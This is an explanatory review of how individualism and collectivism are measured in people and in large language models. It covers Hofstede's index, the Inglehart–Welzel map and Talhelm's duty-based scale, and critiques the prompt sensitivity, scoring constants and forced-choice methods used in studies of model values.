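# Individualist and collectivist leanings in language models, and where they come from

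## What are individualism and collectivism, and how are they measured in people?

Psychologists call a culture individualist if it gives priority to people's own goals and choices, and collectivist if it gives priority to duties and ties within a group, most often the family. They have compared countries this way since about 1980, mainly with questionnaires. More recently, researchers have given the same questionnaires, and similar dilemmas, to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most report that the models' answers are closer to those of Western, individualist populations than to those of people elsewhere. A model's leaning is a systematic tendency in its answers toward individualism or collectivism, and does not imply that the model believes anything. How much these findings mean depends on the questionnaires, which psychologists still debate.

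Suppose a thirty-year-old woman gets a good job offer abroad in the same month that her widowed father begins to need help at home. In a strongly individualist setting, her friends will probably tell her to go, pay for a carer and ring on Sundays, since her father would want her to have her own life. In a strongly collectivist setting, caring for her father is taken as given, and she has to decide what sort of career fits around it. The woman in the collectivist setting need not love her father more or be a warmer person.

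The most often cited definitions come from the psychologist Harry Triandis. *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) quotes his definitions, in which individualists "give priority to personal goals over the goals of collectives", while collectivists either don't distinguish between the two kinds of goal or put their own second. A collectivist daughter who stays with her family may therefore not feel that she has sacrificed anything.

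### Four instruments

Tests of language models borrow from four traditions of measurement, and the oldest is Geert Hofstede's. Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, published an analysis of a survey of IBM employees in 40 countries in 1980. His individualism scale used 14 of the survey's 183 items about work, and according to Heine and colleagues, six of those largely determined a country's score. Wanting "a job which leaves you sufficient time for your personal or family life" raised the score for individualism, while wanting training opportunities or good ventilation and lighting lowered it. The United States was the most individualist country, followed by other English-speaking countries and then the rest of Europe, with Latin America and Asia at the collectivist end. Simply Psychology's *Collectivist Culture* lists Guatemala, Ecuador, Panama, Venezuela and Colombia, rather than any East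 Asian country, as the most collectivist in the original data.

The index in use today, usually written IDV, needs only four questions from Hofstede's later questionnaire, the Values Survey Module. Respondents rate how important certain features of a job are to them, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or none). The 2013 edition then combines the country's average ratings:

IDV = 35 × (job security − time for personal life) + 35 × (a job that family and friends respect − interesting work) + a constant

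Because a low number means high importance, a country whose people highly value personal time and interesting work gets a high score. Researchers can use the constant to shift all the scores into a convenient range.

It is unclear what these items have to do with putting the group first. Heine and colleagues ask how wanting decent working conditions could make anyone more collectivist, and they note that the original factor analysis (a method for finding which answers vary together) had only 40 data points, one per country. They concede, however, that the country ranking fits outside evidence. For instance, it correlates with whether a country's main language lets speakers drop pronouns. According to Komisarof and Akaliyski, The Culture Factor, the consultancy associated with Hofstede's framework, replaced the scores in 2023 after mounting complaints that the data were old and unrepresentative.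 Two sets of "Hofstede scores" are therefore in circulation, and a comparison between a model and a country can come out differently depending on which set the researcher used.

The World Values Survey (WVS) is much broader. It has asked people in many countries about religion, politics, family and morals since the 1980s, and its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its indicators to build a map with two axes. The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and uses answers about the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and what children should learn. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and uses answers about happiness, whether the respondent has signed a petition, whether homosexuality is ever justifiable, whether most people can be trusted, and whether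 free speech and a say in government matter more than order and stable prices.

*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) describes the calculation. The researcher standardises each person's ten answers, extracts the two components that capture the most variation, and rescales them (the self-expression coordinate is 1.81 times the component score plus 0.38). A country's place on the map is the weighted average of its people's coordinates.

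Researchers often read the self-expression end as the individualist end, but the scale wasn't designed to measure individualism, and none of its ten items covers care for ageing parents. Someone can sign petitions, trust strangers and approve of gay marriage, and still give up a job to nurse their father. *Evidence from 43 countries that disease leaves cultures unchanged in the short-term* uses a different WVS measure, a collectivism score based on the qualities that people think children should learn. It adds one point for religious faith and one for obedience, and subtracts one for a feeling of responsibility. The newest work on the subject, described below, instead equates collectivism with responsibility.

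In 1991, the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama started instead from how people define themselves, which they called self-construal. Someone with an independent self-construal sees themselves as separate from others, with their own traits and wishes. Someone with an interdependent self-construal sees their relationships, such as being a daughter, colleague or neighbour, as part of who they are. In 1994, Theodore Singelis turned the idea into a questionnaire that scores the two separately. A typical interdependent item is about respect for the authority figures one interacts with.

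The last tradition splits each pole by attitude to rank. Singelis, Triandis and colleagues (1995), in *Horizontal and Vertical Dimensions of Individualism and Collectivism*, separated a horizontal form, which stresses equality, from a vertical form, which accepts inequality. Triandis and Michele Gelfand later refined the scales. *Nostalgia Proneness and the Collective Self*, which used a short version with a Dutch survey panel, gives items for all four:

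- Horizontal individualism: "My personal identity, independent of others, is very important to me."
- Vertical individualism: "Winning is everything."
- Horizontal collectivism: "To me, pleasure is spending time with others."
- Vertical collectivism: "It is my duty to take care of my family", even at the cost of one's own wishes.

The Dutch averages show why it is risky to treat individualism and collectivism as opposite ends of a single scale. Out of a possible range of 1 to 7, the panel averaged 5.28 on horizontal individualism and 4.81 on vertical collectivism, so on average its members valued both an identity independent of others and a duty to their families. They averaged only 3.36 on vertical individualism. Whether the Dutch count as individualist therefore depends on which of the four scores you use.

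Hofstede's index and the map's country positions are national averages, so they don't show how individuals within a country differ. *Social Motivation to Comply with COVID-19 Guidelines in Daily Life*, a study of South Koreans and Americans, notes that national data can reveal group differences without measuring any one person's psychology. Greco and colleagues calculate that even the map's two axes account for only 39 percent of the variation in individual answers. Education is one source of the remaining variation. Hedrih (2026), in *Why relying on university students skews global psychological research*, reports a study of 95 countries in which higher education, more than wealth, was associated with being culturally closer to Western nations, so a graduate in Lagos may not be typical of Nigerians.

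This matters because psychology has relied heavily on students, especially Western ones. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan coined the acronym WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for the people who take part in most psychological studies. Behavioral Scientist reports that a follow-up a decade later found that 94 percent of studies still used WEIRD participants. Most of the people who wrote the collectivism scales also worked in North America and Europe.

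### The difference that did not appear

Psychologists who used the new questionnaires of the 1990s abroad mostly failed to find that East Asian societies were more concerned with roles, obligations and harmony than Western ones. They had expected to confirm this difference easily, because historians, anthropologists and journalists had long described it.

Heine and colleagues searched the literature for studies that had given such scales to both East Asians and North Americans, and found 76 comparisons of subscales from 21 different measures. The difference ran in the expected direction in 42 of them and in the opposite direction in the other 34. Tossing a fair coin 76 times would give a split at least that uneven about two times in five. (Later accounts speak of 76 studies, very probably referring to this tally, but one study can supply several comparisons.) Heine and colleagues summarise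 a larger meta-analysis, published in 2002 by Daphna Oyserman, Heather Coon and Markus Kemmelmeier, as showing that Japanese and Koreans were about as collectivist as Americans, with somewhat larger differences for Chinese samples. In *Why Your Understanding of Collectivism Is Probably Wrong*, an essay for the Association for Psychological Science, the cultural psychologist Thomas Talhelm writes that the same meta-analysis found Americans to be more collectivist than people in Japan, the Philippines and Tanzania.

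The data may have been accurate. Some Japanese psychologists have argued since the 1990s that their country's collectivism is a stereotype left over from the Second World War, when circumstances pressed people to act together. Most researchers instead suspected two main problems with the questionnaires.

Response style is the simpler of the two. People in some cultures tend to agree with survey items regardless of their content. They will endorse both "I often 'do my own thing'" and "To me, pleasure is spending time with others", although the scale's designers meant those items to indicate opposite leanings. Others choose the middle of the scale whatever the question. Either habit can create or hide differences between countries, and a researcher can partly correct for it by estimating how readily each respondent agrees in general.

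The other is the reference-group effect, which Heine and colleagues explain with height. Suppose men average 5 feet 8 inches in one country and 6 feet in another. A man of 5 feet 9 in the shorter country will say he is fairly tall, and a man of 5 feet 11 in the taller country will say he is fairly short, so comparing their answers would rank them the wrong way round. Questions about independence have the same problem, because "strongly agree" has no fixed meaning. Japanese students judge their own independence against other Japanese students, and Canadian students judge theirs against other Canadians. Comparing their answers therefore obscures the real difference between the countries, and obscures more of it when the difference is larger.

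Heine and colleagues tested this in three steps. They first asked 14 scholars of Japan, none of them psychologists, whether each of the 23 items on Singelis's scale was more typical of Japanese or of North Americans. A majority chose the expected group for every item, and agreement was nearly complete on 16 items. They then gave the questionnaire to people who knew both places, 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Vancouver. Each person filled it in three times, once as written, once with the words "compared to most Japanese" added and once with "compared to most North Americans". Naming the comparison group widened the expected differences. Finally, they found larger differences in collectivism between people of different cultural backgrounds living in one country than between people living in different countries, which makes sense if people in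 the same country judge themselves by the same standard.

The middle experiment has a weakness: someone told to compare herself with "most North Americans" may simply report what she thinks North Americans are like, so her answer measures her stereotype as much as herself. The comparison within one country avoids this problem, and the effect is hard to doubt for questions that ask people to compare themselves with those around them. But if everyone answered purely by comparison with their compatriots, every country's average would be the same, as Heine and colleagues observe. The effect can therefore shrink a real difference between countries, but is much less able to reverse one.

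### Warmth and duty

Some of the differences are the reverse of what researchers expected. In *Defining collectivism as duties in relationships rather than generalized warmth* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026), Talhelm and a large international team argue that a questionnaire built on this definition predicts behaviour better than the older scales do. They tested one in 100 cultures. In a post for Research Communities by Springer Nature, *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course* (2026), Talhelm and three colleagues recount that senior cultural psychologists told Talhelm, then a research assistant at the University of Michigan, that collectivism scales "don't work" and should be avoided. They accept that there is evidence for response styles and reference groups, but argue that both explanations wrongly place the fault in the scales, when psychologists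 had misunderstood collectivism itself.

The most striking exhibit is a pair of items. The team asked cultural psychologists to guess whether Chinese or American respondents would agree more with "Winning is everything", and most guessed the Americans. They also expected more agreement in China with a statement that relationships matter more than one's own accomplishments. Rutar (2026), in *Westerners are warm fuzzy collectivists, not competitive egoists*, reproduces the actual averages on the 1-to-7 scale:

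| Item | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| "Winning is everything" | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Relationships matter more than my own accomplishments | 3.7 | 4.6 |

The experts got the direction of both differences wrong. A general habit of agreeing cannot explain this pattern, since it would raise the Chinese average in both rows. A preference for the middle of the scale explains more of it, because both Chinese averages are near the midpoint of 4 and the American ones are further away. But that preference would not move an average across the midpoint, and in the second row the two countries' averages are on opposite sides of it. Response style may well exaggerate the contrast without fully explaining it.

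Talhelm's explanation is that the old scales mixed two things. The first, which the team calls "warm fuzzy" collectivism, is a general warmth toward other people. People high in it express their warm feelings readily, dislike competition and self-interest, and draw no sharp line between close friends and strangers. The statement "To me, pleasure is spending time with others" reflects this kind of collectivism. The second, which the team calls responsibilism, is a sense of binding duty toward particular people, such as parents, relatives and close friends. Someone high in responsibilism need not be cheerful about these duties and may feel little for strangers.

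An earlier experiment, from 2019, had similar results. Talhelm describes it in the Association for Psychological Science essay. Participants read about situations such as an eager coworker offering to look over an important project, then wrote what might happen next. In China, 38 percent of the responses expressed suspicion, for example that the coworker would throw pages away out of envy, compared with 16 percent in the United States. Yet the Chinese participants were also more likely to describe coworkers as a kind of family. Within China, people from rice-growing regions, where farmers had to share irrigation and labour, were more wary of their peers than people from wheat-growing regions. On this view, close ties bring rivalry and watchfulness as well as obligations, so agreeing that "Winning is everything" seems less out of place in a collectivist society.

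To separate duty from warmth, the team wrote a new questionnaire about concrete obligations, such as whether families should care for ageing parents at home. According to ResponseSource's press release *New study challenges traditional cultural ideas about collectivism*, the sample was 12,247 people in 100 countries with about 90 percent of the world's population. Responsibilism scores were highest in Africa and South Asia, lower in East, Southeast and Central Asia, and lowest in North America, Europe and Australia. The new scores overlapped little with those from eight of the most-cited collectivism scales.

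The team then checked the scores against behaviour and norms outside the questionnaire. The scores predicted better than the older scales how much blood people give for relatives compared with strangers, how many people live alone, and whether people expect a friend to lie for them in court. *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism* (Dolan, 2026) adds multigenerational households to the list. According to Rutar, where responsibilism is high, people donate less blood to strangers, return fewer lost wallets, and are more accepting of lying in court for a friend.

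Some of these checks are stronger evidence than others. A questionnaire that asks whether old parents should live with their children should predict how many people live alone. The close match that Rutar notes with the Global Collectivism Index is also to be expected, since that index is built from behaviour that emphasises family and kinship. Blood donation and perjury are further from the wording of the questions, so predicting them is stronger evidence that the questionnaire works. The country scores are based on around 120 people per country on average, which is enough to tell Africa from Europe but probably not enough to rank neighbouring countries.

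Published criticism so far concerns the framing more than the data. In *Defining collectivism as duties in relationships rather than generalized warmth*, a short blog commentary, Downes (2026) allows that the paper may have found a genuine mischaracterisation of collectivism, but calls the article odd and its terminology loaded, and wonders whether it might mislead readers. The complaint about wording is fair, since "warm fuzzy" is not a neutral name for a value that many people take seriously. Years earlier, a reader commenting on Talhelm's essay raised a more substantial doubt. The reader noted that psychologists already use the item about ageing parents to measure familism in Hispanic communities, and suggested that familism may deserve to be a separate concept. If so, the new scale measures something real and predictive that need not be called collectivism. The older scales also covered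 duty, as in the vertical collectivism item quoted above, although Talhelm has another paper in press titled *Vertical collectivism does not measure what it claims to measure*.

Nine months earlier, *Individualism–Collectivism* (Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues, 2025) had presented a rival reconstruction, a new index for 102 countries and territories based on the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The index has three parts: personal freedom versus conformity, tolerance versus the exclusion of people who are different, and equality versus discrimination by group. *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* (Harris, 2025) reports that Sweden is the most individualist country, at 75.7 out of 100. Britain is seventh at 69.4, and the United States is 7.5 points below Britain. Japan and the United States differ by only 2.2 points. The most collectivist countries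 are Bangladesh, Egypt and Myanmar. By this measure, Hofstede's figures had overstated the individualism of English-speaking countries by 27 points and the collectivism of East Asia by 22.

Both new indices place the strongest collectivism in parts of Africa and South Asia, and neither equates individualism with selfishness. They differ on East Asia. Akaliyski and colleagues put Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among the individualists, along with other prosperous and secure societies, whereas East Asia as a region scores well above the West on responsibilism. I don't think either index has to be wrong. A society can grow tolerant and free in its public values while sons and daughters still expect to look after their parents, which would explain the difference.

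The choice of scale matters when testing a chatbot. A chatbot that sounds friendly, rejects competition and expresses goodwill toward everyone will score higher on collectivism on several of the older scales, but if Talhelm is right, that profile is characteristically Western.

### How a language model is made

A language model could acquire an individualist or collectivist leaning at more than one stage of its training. Developers begin with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a survey question, a base model may answer it or may write more survey questions, since one question in a survey is usually followed by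 another. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to imitate good answers to example prompts, written by people or by other models. In preference optimisation, people or other models compare alternative answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate model to predict those preferences and then rewards the assistant for answers that score well. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the assistant directly from the compared pairs, without that separate model. The people who wrote the pretraining text, the writers of the examples and the judges of the answers may all have individualist or collectivist leanings of their own, which the model could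 pick up.

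## How is a survey given to a language model, and how far can the score be trusted?

Researchers usually test for a leaning by pasting a survey question into a prompt, listing the permitted answers and asking the model to pick one. Some instead write dilemmas with two options, and others ask the model for advice and have someone grade the reply. All of these formats have the weaknesses of human questionnaires, plus new ones. The new weaknesses mostly undermine precise claims, such as that a model's score is very close to Denmark's, and do less harm to broad ones, such as that a whole group of models answers more like Westerners than like Egyptians.

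### Asking outright

A person filling in Hofstede's questionnaire reads "have security of employment" and circles a number from 1 to 5. To give the same item to a model, the researcher rewrites it as a question, adds the five options and tells the model to reply with only the number, which a short program then extracts from the reply. Models choose their words partly at random, to a degree the researcher sets with a parameter called temperature, so careful studies ask each question several times. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) put 63 items from Hofstede's module and the World Values Survey to ten models in 11 languages, with four versions of each prompt, and collected 332,640 answers.

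Because people saw the same wording and the same scale, a researcher can compare the model's answers with a country's. But people rarely talk to chatbots this way, and early models often didn't pick an answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined this problem using the Political Compass Test, a web quiz of 62 statements that offers four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier papers that had used this quiz on language models worded the prompt to force a choice. When Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out, four of their ten models never picked an option, and the most compliant model picked one only about three-quarters of the time. In a sample of 100 responses that didn't pick an option, 63 argued both sides.

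They then tried various ways of forcing an answer, the most extreme being a warning that without one the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, but GPT-4 hardly ever did. If a model takes a side only under such pressure, its answer is poor evidence of what it tells its users.

Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers reversed in this way on 23 of the 62 statements. Rewording the prompt could move a model on the quiz's two-axis chart by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Still, both models in this part of the study stayed in the economically left, socially libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

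Those models are long obsolete. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn cite work by Moore and colleagues in which larger models were fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, though less so on controversial topics. But the problem remains. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) took 180 opinion questions with survey results from 15 countries and put them to five of the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without changing the questions themselves, they reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries. Reordering the options could therefore move a model's answers from close to one country's to close to another's.

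Researchers can easily account for the order of the options by asking each question both ways round and averaging the answers. Röttger and colleagues found that only three of the 12 earlier papers had tested their results against any change of wording or order.

### Four questions and a missing constant

A single answer can greatly change a score on Hofstede's individualism index. The index is a constant, C, plus two differences between average answers, each multiplied by 35. The question wording below comes from Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), and the averages are invented.

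| Question | How important is it to have or do this? | Average (1 = of utmost importance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "sufficient time for your personal or home life" | 1.8 |
| 4 | "security of employment" | 2.4 |
| 6 | "work that is interesting" | 1.6 |
| 9 | "a job respected by your family and friends" | 2.6 |

This group cares more about free time than about security, which adds 35 × 0.6 = 21 points. It also cares more about interesting work than about a respected job, which adds 35 × 1.0 = 35 points. Its index is 56 + C.

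In a sample of 100 people, if one person changes one answer by one step, the index moves by about a third of a point. A model that gives one fixed answer per question behaves like a sample of one, so the same change moves its index by 35 points. Before the constant is added, its score can only be a multiple of 35. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) lists published scores of 91 for the United States and 25 for Saudi Arabia, both from before the 2023 revision. Two one-step changes can move a model's index by 70 points, which is more than the 66-point gap between the two countries.

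The constant C is another problem, because the questionnaire's manual lets the researcher choose it and nobody has published the constants behind the country scores. The group above scores 91 with C = 35, the same as the United States, and 25 with C = −31, the same as Saudi Arabia. Asseri and Asseri, following Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, point out that the distance between a model's index and a published country score therefore has no fixed meaning.

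Rescaling doesn't solve this, because the result depends on which raw scores the researcher treats as 0 and 100. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) converts its models' scores to a range of 0 to 100 because the published scores use that range. Without its constant, the formula can give scores from −280 to +280. Mapping that whole range onto 0 to 100 would shrink a difference of 66 points to 12.

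The difference between two groups' scores is safer to use than either score alone, because the constant cancels when you subtract one from the other. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) leaves the constants out for this reason. Masoud and colleagues, in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), avoided the problem by checking whether a model ranks countries in the same order as the published scores.

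Even comparing the differences between scores requires comparable groups. In a 2013 article, Hofstede complained about two researchers who had surveyed 329 Arab students at a university in the United Arab Emirates, compared them with IBM employees from around 1970, and said they were surprised when the scores disagreed. He insisted on matched samples, meaning groups that are alike in every measurable way except nationality. He wrote that new surveys usually reproduce the differences between countries but shouldn't be expected to reproduce his published scores. Masoud and colleagues give the example that comparing an Italian chef's answers with a Japanese engineer's is a poor way to learn about Italy and Japan. A chatbot has no job, age or employer, so it's hard to say which group of people would match it.

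Asseri and Asseri compare a model's answers only with other answers from the same model. They tested JEV, a model released by TypeSafe in September 2026 that returns a probability for each answer option and never writes text. They asked it to answer as 12 Saudis and 12 Americans with the same mix of ages and sexes, phrased the request in eight ways, and collected 288,000 answers. In their main English version, the Saudi personas scored 73.6 points lower on individualism than the American ones, close to the published gap of 66.

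Across Hofstede's six dimensions taken together, the difference between the personas was in broadly the same direction as the published difference in all eight versions. Its size along that direction varied more, from 87 to 107 percent of the published size in English and from 42 to 72 percent in Arabic. JEV's answers barely changed when the same prompt was repeated, so repetition alone would not have revealed how much the phrasing mattered. The design measures how the model portrays Saudis and Americans, which may or may not resemble the people themselves.

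The index has a more basic problem, which is that its four questions don't form a consistent scale even when people answer them. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, gave them to 22,863 people in 57 countries. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a scale's items vary together, was 0.04, where researchers normally want at least 0.70. The resulting country scores correlated only 0.23 with the published ones. The questions themselves are probably at fault, rather than the samples, which were mostly students who may have had little experience of work. The same samples reproduced a different measure, of how much people value autonomy, quite well (a correlation of 0.65 with the World Values Survey). Translation adds uncertainty too, since the questionnaire's official page, *VSM 2013*, posts volunteers' translations without checking them.

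A model's position on individualism also doesn't reveal its other values. Khan and colleagues had models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as if they were people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions. Grouping them by only one or two dimensions gave groups that resembled the originals little more than chance would produce. Real people's scores showed the same pattern, so this seems to be a property of Hofstede's dimensions rather than a fault of the models. Calling a model "American" because it values free time and interesting work goes well beyond the evidence.

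### Comparing the spread of answers

A country where half the people strongly agree with a statement and half strongly disagree has the same average answer as one where everyone is undecided. Many studies therefore compare whole distributions, setting the share of people who chose each option against the share of the model's answers that fell on it. One simple measure adds up the absolute differences between these shares and halves the total.

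Suppose people in country X split 30, 40, 20 and 10 percent across four options, and people in country Y split 10, 30, 40 and 20. The distance between the two countries is 30 points. A model that always picks the second option is 60 points from X and 70 from Y. A study could truthfully report that the model is closer to X than to Y, even though the model is twice as far from X as Y is.

A similar effect probably helps explain the most dramatic number in Khan and colleagues' paper. They told models to answer as people from each of 15 countries, and found that the distance between models and countries was on average 6.14 times the distance between one country and another. With a prompt optimised on half of the questions, the ratio fell to 1.94. They conclude that people from other countries are better stand-ins for a given country than a model is. But each country's figures are averages over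 many people, which brings them closer together, while a model at temperature zero gives one whole-number answer per question. A single Nigerian picked at random would probably also be further from the Nigerian average than the Pakistani average is. The large drop between the two prompts does show that much of the failure came from the wording.

It's also unclear what a model's spread of answers represents. If a model chooses an option in 60 percent of trials, that figure doesn't describe how many people hold a view, as it would in a survey of Kenyans. Asseri and Asseri make the same point about JEV's probabilities, which express how certain the model is rather than how far people agree. Comparing a model's answers with people's makes more sense when the researcher says whose answers the model is supposed to reproduce. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tests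 GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 World Values Survey questions, with separate prompts that tell the model where the user lives, ask it to play someone from that country, or ask it to predict how people there would answer. These prompts produce different results, so researchers can't treat them as interchangeable.

### Placing a model on the map

A model's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map seems more reliable than an index score, because anyone can repeat the calculation behind it. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on the map among 107 countries and territories. Others have since done the same, including Nguyen and Ahmad, who placed 12 models in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) and asked how trustworthy the positions are.

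They calculated the map in the usual way, by standardising the average answers of 88 countries with complete data, extracting two components and rescaling them. They then put each model's answers through the same steps. A higher x means stronger self-expression values, and a higher y means more secular-rational values.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini all rated the acceptability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, a score no country could average unless every citizen answered 10. The table shows the results for the models Nguyen and Ahmad tested under a neutral prompt, with a measure of unreliability explained below.

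| Model | Developed in | x | y | Questions with a noise ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | US | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | US | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | US | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | US | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | US | none | none | 4 of 8 |
| Mistral-7B | Europe | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
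| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| AceGPT-7B | Saudi Arabia and China | none | none | 4 of 9 |

All ten models with a position on the map fall in its self-expressive half, including the four from China, but they are scattered within it. The three Qwen2.5 models differ mainly in size, yet the largest is more than four units below the other two on the secular-rational axis.

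To estimate how much of this is noise, Nguyen and Ahmad asked each question with ten different random seeds (the numbers that start a model's random choices). They also asked it under 30 different opening instructions, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being", with a neutral, a friendly or a combative tone. For each model and question they then calculated

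noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers across seeds, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation across instructions. The denominator, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to that question. A ratio above 1 means a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable model-question pairs (42 percent). The median was 0.87, and the highest was 5.56. Claude's ratios are probably too low because its interface has no seed setting, so the study counted its seed variation as zero.

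Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, about as far as some countries lie from each other, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer on homosexuality differed from its baseline under 25 of the 29 other instructions. The paper calls these changes "sign flips", which is an overstatement because it counts any different number on the ten-point scale as a flip. The standard deviation was 1.23 points, so most of the changes were probably small.

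Llama3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every instruction, and AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, refused the one on national pride. A model's position can't be calculated without all ten answers, so neither model has one. Developers train models to be careful on the topics where countries differ most, so leaving out refused questions removes some of the most informative ones.

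Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can make the answers noisier. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked AceGPT about "the role of God" for this reason, that question became the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. The ratio fell to 0.95 when they restored the survey's own wording. As an illustration, they also filled in AceGPT's missing answer on national pride with the midpoint of the scale. This placed the model at about (0.5, 1.5), near East Asian and East European countries and far from any Arab one, but they rightly decline to treat this as a real position.

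Nguyen and Ahmad therefore argue that the Western clustering is better evidence of how researchers have administered the survey than of what is in the training data. Their ratio is too weak to support this, because its denominator, the "signal", is the spread between models. If 12 models averaged between 8.5 and 9.5 on the acceptability of homosexuality, and each varied by a point from one prompt to the next, the ratio would be well above 1 for all of them, and nobody could say which model was the most liberal. But every one of them would still be far from a country that averages 3. A high ratio therefore shows that you can't tell the models apart, but it doesn't rule out a leaning that they all share. A shared leaning may even produce the high ratio, since the denominator is small when models agree closely.

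To test the shared leaning, one would instead divide by the distance between the models' answers and a country's. The ratio also describes a single round of questions, whereas the positions in the table average over ten instructions, which should remove some of the noise. Changes of tone don't support the argument either, since on average both the friendly and the combative prompts pushed the models further toward self-expression and secular values.

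A better reason for doubt is that Nguyen and Ahmad varied the opening instructions but not the questions or their options. In the World Values Survey, the first option on happiness, trust and signing petitions is the self-expressive one (very happy, most people can be trusted, have signed). Bulté and Rigouts Terryn note that models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. If all 12 models did this, their answers would shift in the same direction, and because the order never changed, the shift would look like a shared value. This could hardly explain everything, since four models answered 10 on homosexuality, the last option. But anyone repeating the study should shuffle the options.

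### A or B

Some researchers stopped asking models for their opinions because the models refused or chose answers near the middle of the scale. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) first asked three small open models to answer survey questions as people from particular countries. Llama refused 30 percent of the questions when the prompt contained a detailed profile of the country, and 40 percent of Qwen's answers were 5 or 6 out of 10. So they turned the map's ten topics into 600 dilemmas about family, work and law. For instance, the question of how important religion is became a dilemma in which an employer proposes to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support the plan (A) or oppose it (B).

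The model never gets to write its answer. Before a language model produces a word, it calculates a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. Dang and colleagues read off the scores for "A" and "B" and calculate

P = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋))

where z₊ is the score of the option at the secular or self-expressive pole and z₋ is the score of the other. Scores of 2 and 1 give P = 0.73. They assign the letters at random, which deals with any preference for A, and average P over many dilemmas.

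This gives a finely graded number for every question and every model, as long as the researcher can see the scores. But the formula counts only the two letters. If the model gives "A" a probability of 2 percent and "B" 1 percent, and would almost certainly have begun with something like "It depends", P is still 0.67, which looks like a moderate preference. It's safer to say that the method measures what the model would choose if it had to than to say, as Dang and colleagues do, that it reaches values beneath the model's surface persona. Such a forced choice matters more for a program that makes decisions than for a conversation.

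The dilemmas also have to represent the right values. Two human annotators and a language model checked the 300 that the study used for testing, and 296 passed. In a harder test, 65 people in Vietnam answered both the survey questions and the matching dilemmas, and their survey answers predicted their choices on six of the ten topics. The holiday example suggests why some dilemmas might fail. A devout Hindu whose employer closes for Christmas may well support elective holidays *because* religion matters to her. A sample from one country also can't show whether the dilemmas would rank countries correctly.

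Khan and colleagues show how much the lack of a middle option can matter. Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between pairs of outcomes and reported that it valued human lives differently by nationality, with Americans below Chinese people and Chinese people below Pakistanis. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries and found a ranking when the answer scale had four points and no middle. When they added a neutral fifth option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The ranking may be a real tendency that doesn't show when the model can answer neutrally, or just a habit for breaking ties. In either case, a user who never forces the choice will not see it.

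### Grading advice

Free-text advice is the closest of these formats to how people use chatbots. The researcher describes a situation, such as the daughter with a job offer abroad and a father who needs help, and asks what she should do. The model replies in its own words. People or other language models then grade the reply, perhaps from 1 (put the family first) to 5 (put your own plans first). Bulté and Rigouts Terryn describe several early versions. Kharchenko and colleagues asked five models for advice on problems built around Hofstede's dimensions, and Ren and colleagues turned 44 psychological questionnaires into requests for advice.

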